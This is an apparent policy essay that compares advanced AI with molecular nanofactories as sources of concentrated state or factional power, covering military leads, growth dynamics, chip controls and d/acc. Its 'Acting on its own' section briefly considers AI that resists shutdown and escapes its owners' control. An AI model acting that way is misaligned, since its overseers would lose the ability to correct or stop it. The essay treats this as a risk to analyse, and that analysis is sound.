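AI with ordinary factories would grow much more slowly. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) estimates that physical capital, such as robots and machinery, would take about a year to double soon after AGI arrived. At that rate, a country with a month's lead would have about 6% more physical capital. Forethought later added that faster doubling was more plausible if AI had already improved itself a great deal.

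Energy accounts for some of the difference. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay about self-copying robot factories, objected that energy needs limit how fast a solar-powered factory can double. Today's solar panels take very roughly a year to generate the energy used to make them. Even if all their energy went into making more panels, their number could double only about every eight months. Phoenix thought solar collectors made in a nanofactory would take a few days to generate the energy used to make them.

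AI might not need to manufacture anything, though. In *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND asked US senators to imagine a laboratory whose next model could do the work of a million programmers on demand, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers. He feared that this could lead to a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not retaliate in kind. A month's lead would be worth far more if the victim needed two months to repair its defences than if it needed a week.

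Mitre also told the senators that, historically, adopting a new military technology well has mattered more than making the breakthrough first. This is a reason to doubt that a short lead in AI would be decisive. An AI system might invent a brilliant way to use swarms of drones, but an army would still have to build the drones, train with them and reorganise itself. Nanofactories would let the army build the drones faster, but they wouldn't shorten the reorganisation.

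Over several years, AI could produce a large material advantage as well. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner imagined robot factories producing millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones, with economic growth of tens of per cent a year. If two equal economies grew by 30% and 3% a year, the first would be about ten times as large as the second after a decade. That advantage might be decisive, but rivals would have most of the decade to respond.

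### Could either technology defeat nuclear deterrence?

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI could not give a state a decisive military advantage over a nuclear power. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, a major war was like a wrestling match, which the larger and stronger side tended to win. Between nuclear powers it is more like an auction, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

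A state could escape the auction only by destroying its rival's weapons before launch or stopping nearly all of them afterwards. Fearon argues that AI could not make either reliable. Thousands of separate steps would have to work the first time, with no realistic test beforehand. The rival could respond with decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, or hide weapons in the attacker's own country. He notes that smugglers get huge quantities of drugs across borders, so a state might do the same with small nuclear devices.

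He also complains that people who predict otherwise are playing "Calvinball", the *Calvin and Hobbes* game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AI can do anything that physics allows, no defence is possible and there is nothing to discuss. Gubrud's insect-sized saboteurs and quickly dug shelters deserve some of the same suspicion.

But Fearon's argument is weaker against nanofactories than against AI. He points out that automating a first strike would take far more hardware, all of it liable to fail. Nanofactories could supply that hardware, including spares and enough sensors to make smuggling harder. They could also build shelters, which would reduce the damage a surviving warhead could do. His point about testing still holds, because the attacker could not rehearse against the real enemy however much equipment it had.

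AI would be more useful for finding targets and coordinating an attack, while nanofactories would be more useful for carrying it out and surviving retaliation. A state with both would threaten deterrence much more than a state with only one.

In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders expect a technology to do. A government might attack a rival's laboratories because it wrongly believed the rival was about to become able to disarm it with a first strike. Either technology could create this danger, but only if leaders take that technology seriously, and at present they take only AI seriously.

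### Does the lead grow by itself?

If two states have identical nanofactories, the leader's proportional advantage stays the same while both grow freely, then shrinks once their growth is limited. An advantage in AI could widen, because AI can do the research that produces better AI and an economy with automated workers can use its output to make more of them.

Forethought represents the second process with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k sets the overall speed. Larger economies grow faster under this equation. Suppose two blocs start with 60% and 40% of world output, a ratio of 1.5. When the larger bloc has grown tenfold, it is 6 times the size of the other, and when it has grown a hundredfold, it is 51 times the size. The equation eventually gives infinite output, so it can describe only a limited period.

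A country with less than half of world output could not outgrow the rest of the world by itself, because the other countries could trade with each other and form a larger bloc. The United States has about a quarter of world output. Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought suggests that a similar change could give the United States about 70%. But its rivals could copy its inventions. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. American companies would have strong commercial reasons to resist such an effort.

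*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) reports thousands of simulations of two competing blocs. The leader starts with better AI, wider use of it and more computing hardware, and the simulations track whether these gaps close. About 20% of runs tended back towards parity. In 39 to 62% of all runs, depending on the length of the initial lead and the speed of investment, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Of the runs that reached this ratio, 96% included AI that accelerated its own improvement.

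These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The self-improvement parameter was drawn uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5, so it was positive in more than 60% of runs by assumption. The model also assumes that AI can replace any human worker and never escapes control. The model is better evidence about what would make a lead grow than about how likely that is.

The simulations are also of limited use for judging nanofactories. In about 4% of the extreme cases, the leader pulled away by reinvesting its income in hardware, without any self-improving AI. This is the closest parallel to a factory that builds factories. But Sytsma based the hardware figures on data centres and chip plants, which take years to build, so a factory that doubled in 12 hours would be far outside that range.

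Nanofactories could also contribute to research. Phoenix wrote that whoever controlled them would be able to make more computers than the rest of the world combined. If AI research is limited by computing power, a lead in manufacturing would become a lead in AI and start to widen. Without advanced AI, the extra computers would help engineers test designs but would not replace the engineers.

A lead in either technology could become permanent if the leader used it to take new territory. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so far more is available in space. Forethought points out that a country with 90% of world output might claim 90% of the solar system's resources and keep them even after its rivals had copied all its technology. The calculation in which a follower catches up after a few days assumes equal resources, which the follower might not have after such an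 expansion. Nanofactories would probably make the expansion easier, because they could build spacecraft and solar collectors cheaply.

### Doing without other people

AI can more clearly replace people than molecular manufacturing can. Gubrud expected that leaders could order a fully automated military into action "without delay or resistance", and Buterin has much the same fear about robot armies. A ruler with only nanofactories could make any number of aircraft and rifles but would need people to use them, and those people could refuse.

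Some oppressive machines need very little intelligence, which makes that difference smaller. Gubrud mentioned guns that fire automatically when they detect an enemy. Phoenix expected cheap, tiny surveillance devices to allow an unprecedented invasion of privacy. A government could do a lot of harm with both, although crude automatic weapons are better suited to confining people to their homes than to running a country.

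Nanofactories would also remove a ruler's economic dependence on the population. Drexler observed in 1986 that states had always needed people as workers, and he feared what totalitarian governments would do once they no longer did. Governments funded by oil revenue already need less from their taxpayers, and many of them are dictatorships, though researchers disagree about how much of that is due to oil. A nanofactory would supply a government with most manufactured goods as well as money. Gubrud worried about "feudal concentrations of wealth" among industrialists and about how people would be treated once the economy no longer needed them.

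The owner of advanced AI would still depend on other people at first. Forethought expects American AI to be most valuable when combined with people, machines and raw materials in other countries. For example, German workers might follow its instructions to build robots in German factories. Because the robots would be in Germany, the German government would have some say over them. A country with advanced AI but few robots would therefore have to share some of its power, while a country with nanofactories could do more of the physical work at home.

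Fearon raises a different limit. Large projects involve people with conflicting interests and private information, and more intelligence does not remove those conflicts. He is right about a government that still has to bargain with its generals and contractors, but this limit would not constrain a ruler who had replaced them all.

### Copying, theft and concealment

AI developers have so far found it hard to keep their advances from rivals. Forethought cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developers copied and improved on American training methods. When OpenAI announced its model o1, it published a graph showing that performance rose with the computing power the model used to answer. Forethought thinks the announcement alone made similar models much easier to build. When a company sells access to a model, rivals can also train their own models on its output, a practice called distillation.

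The best models that anyone can download are now Chinese, and they are some months behind the leading American ones. Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, for download (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

A gap of a few months could matter much more if AI sped up research. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that spies and imitators would still work at an ordinary human pace. If the leader's research ran at 100 times the normal speed, a three-month delay in copying would equal 25 years of progress. But stealing the weights would give the thief all the progress up to the date of the theft. The thief would still need enough computers to run the model on a useful scale, and would have to steal again as the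 leader advanced.

A nanofactory would be easier to hide than an AI model before anyone stole it. Its owner could keep it in a guarded building and release only its products, which would probably reveal more about their structure than about the machinery that made them. An AI company that wants customers has to let millions of people use its model, or at least see the model's answers.

A stolen nanofactory would be harder to contain than a stolen AI model. Phoenix described nanofactories as "self-contained, incredibly valuable and easily concealed", and expected a black market in them to be difficult to prevent. With enough energy, one stolen factory could become 1,000 within days, whereas someone who stole an AI model would still have to find a data centre to run it. A monopoly on nanofactories might therefore be more complete than one on AI, but end more suddenly.

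### Chips, carbon and electricity

Outsiders can restrain even the leading country in AI, because no country makes advanced chips by itself. Forethought notes that to replace ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, the United States would have to rediscover everything the company has learned. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage discusses chips that regulators could deactivate remotely. Buterin's plan for weekly signatures depends on the same bottleneck in chip production.

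However, control of chips may come too late. Sytsma tested a policy in which the follower waited until the leader had five times its income before trying to restrict the leader's hardware and research. The strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without self-improving AI but in only 12% of cases with it. Better software could also let a country do more with the chips it already had.

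Nanofactories would have no obvious equivalent of ASML. They would use common materials, mostly carbon, and one factory could make another. Early models might need special chemicals, and a large build-up would use so much power that satellites could probably detect the heat. But once a state could make its own solar collectors, foreign governments would have little left to withhold.

A country that controls the supply of advanced chips can keep other countries from using AI on a large scale. That control can be used to create an AI monopoly, or by outsiders to check one. Nobody could control the supply of carbon and sunlight for molecular manufacturing in the same way, so both the leader in that technology and its followers would be harder to stop.

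It would be hard to control how a country uses the technology in both cases. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues' collection, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military versions are often identical. Inspectors would have to see so many economic and military secrets that governments would refuse. Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for example with special hardware or watermarks.

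Nanofactories have the same problem, since one that made tractors yesterday could make missiles today. CRN's factories with built-in limits would have provided a recognisable civilian version. They might have worked better than watermarks, because the limits would have prevented a factory from making missiles, rather than just labelling it as one that doesn't. But this would have worked only until someone removed the limits.

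### Acting on its own

Unlike a nanofactory, AI might pursue aims of its own. Mitre's five problems include AI that becomes an independent actor and resists being switched off. This is a strong reason to treat AI with special caution, but it is not a reason to think that AI would concentrate power in human hands, because an AI that escaped control would take power away from its owners.

The possibility that an AI might turn on its owner could discourage someone from using it to take over, but this offers little reassurance. Brundage argues that competition is already leading companies to cut corners on safety, and a ruler who expected to win might do the same.

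Gubrud discussed the possibility that machines would escape human control, but he found "a technology committed to warfare and divided against itself" more frightening. His ranking makes sense if most of the danger comes from governments. Anyone who thinks advanced AI will be very difficult to control has a reason to disagree with him. The same reason supports making an exception for AI, but it doesn't apply to nanofactories.

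### Three claims of equality

The table gives a verdict on each comparison when the two technologies are mature but separate.

| Comparison | Which would concentrate power more? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Military gain from a month's lead | Nanofactories | They could double in days |
| A lead that grows by itself | AI | Better AI can speed up AI research |
| Less need for other people | AI | It can replace soldiers and officials |
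| Copying, theft and concealment | Unclear | AI leaks more in normal use, but one stolen nanofactory can make others |
| Inputs that outsiders control | Unclear | Chips can restrain a leader or shut out its followers |
| Acting on its own | Neither | An AI that took power would not be giving it to a person |

The claim that the argument applies equally to both technologies in principle holds up fairly well. Either could let one state pull ahead of its rivals faster than they could respond, and either would make a government less dependent on its people. Anyone who makes an exception for AI purely because it could give one group unchecked power would have to make one for mature nanofactories too to be consistent. Fearon's argument about deterrence does not change this, because if nuclear weapons would prevent domination, they would weaken the case for both exceptions, and probably the one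 for AI more.

Nanofactories without AI would leave soldiers free to refuse orders, and a defender of the AI exception could point to this difference. But it addresses only the fear of a coup. A state whose soldiers were willing to fight for it could still use nanofactories to overwhelm other countries.

The argument applies equally in kind but not in degree, and the difference in degree depends on who is seeking power. Nanofactories seem more dangerous as a means for one state to dominate others, because they could produce weapons quickly and help counter nuclear retaliation, while AI seems more dangerous as a means for a faction to dominate its own country. The judgment about states is less certain, since it depends on Phoenix's doubling times and on designs that work early. If a nanofactory took a month to copy itself, much of its advantage over AI with ordinary robots would disappear.

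The risk from AI is more urgent than the risk from molecular manufacturing. Companies already sell AI that can do a lot of skilled work, and Brundage forecast in 2025 that it would be able to do most economically valuable computer tasks by 2027. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the most dangerous time may be the uncertain period before AGI, when governments can easily misjudge each other. Countries are now in that period. In molecular manufacturing, researchers have so far made only small patterns of atoms, and Snodin thought an advanced version was very unlikely by 2040 without transformative AI. Even if a nanofactory monopoly would be several times worse than an AI monopoly, AI should get most of the attention now.

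### If AI builds the nanofactory

Snodin and Gubrud both recognised that advanced AI might considerably shorten the wait for mature molecular manufacturing. A supporter of the AI exception could therefore argue that nanofactories need no separate treatment, because a world that handles AI well will also decide well about nanofactories, and a rule about nanofactories will not help if the world handles AI badly.

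This is a good argument for dealing with AI first, but a weaker one for treating AI as the only exception. An AI monopoly would be frightening partly because its owner might get nanofactories before anyone else, so the argument depends on nanofactories being dangerous too.

Preventing a monopoly on AI might also not be enough. Suppose governments ensure that ten countries have equally capable and obedient AI. All ten could then ask it to design a nanofactory, and they might succeed within weeks of each other, which is the race between near equals that Gubrud feared. The agreement on AI would have kept power divided until then, but it would not have set rules for what each country could build next.

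Advances in AI could also depend on molecular manufacturing. Gubrud thought that assemblers could produce a sudden increase in machine intelligence by making computers with enormous numbers of parts. A country that had accepted limits on AI chips could then use assemblers to make its own chips and ignore the limits. Molecular manufacturing seems much less likely to come first than AI, given the current state of both, but the possibility means that controls on AI would need to cover this new way of making chips.

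If AI does develop nanofactories, people may have very little time between the first serious signs and a working factory, so the low chance of getting one soon without AI is a poor guide to how much warning there would be. Some small preparations would be sensible now, such as deciding which laboratory results should cause concern and asking AI companies to watch for attempts to design self-copying factories. A large programme devoted to nanofactories would be hard to justify while nobody is close to having one.

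### What this means for d/acc

Buterin's programme can easily accommodate the comparison between AI and molecular manufacturing. His definition of d/acc does not mention AI, and he traces the concentration of power back to transport and surveillance. However, his idea that only AI requires special restraint needs to change. For concentrated power, a better test for any technology would be whether a short lead could become overwhelming and whether its owner could do without other people's consent. AI meets both conditions now, and mature molecular manufacturing would meet them later. AI would still be an exception because of the separate risks of extinction and loss of control.

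Molecular manufacturing would be an awkward case for d/acc because it looks decentralised. A village that could make its own medicine, water filters and solar panels would depend much less on governments and large companies, which is close to what Buterin hopes for from vaccines that anyone can make. But an unrestricted nanofactory could also let the village build an arsenal. A supporter of d/acc would probably want to speed up sensors, protective equipment and machines that make only a few useful things, and hold back general-purpose nanofactories until defences were ready.

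Buterin's emergency brake would not work for mature molecular manufacturing. It relies on a few companies making the chips for industrial AI, so that somebody can build a signature requirement into them. The first nanofactories might have a similar lock, but a single unlocked one could make as many more as its owner wanted. The restrictions would therefore have to be in place before the first factory left the laboratory.

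Some defensive measures would be useful whichever technology came first. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make itself resilient enough to survive a rival's breakthrough, instead of staking everything on reaching AGI first. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette (2026) suggests that American forces use AI to exploit large numbers, deception, secure computer systems and mission command (letting local commanders decide how to carry out their orders). A country that had spread out its forces and could keep working without its central networks would be harder to defeat with either AI or nanofactories. These are plans for one country's armed forces, though, and Buterin would want some of the same resilience for people who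 do not trust their own government.

Special restraint also needs somebody to enforce it, and the enforcer gains power. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, a new model from Anthropic. The ban lasted less than three weeks, and the Brennan Center (2026) called it chaotic. In August the government reportedly finished a framework for releasing the most advanced models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as "voluntary" in name only. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is still unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether companies may share their models with other governments.

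There may be good security reasons for such controls, but a government that can decide in private who gets the best AI could keep it for itself. Extending the exception to nanofactories would give that government a say over a technology that could make almost anything. For d/acc, this is an argument for published rules and enforcement that no single state controls. Buterin already asks for both in his plan for AI hardware. They would matter at least as much for nanofactories, because cutting off the supply of chips would not bring a nanofactory's owner back under control.
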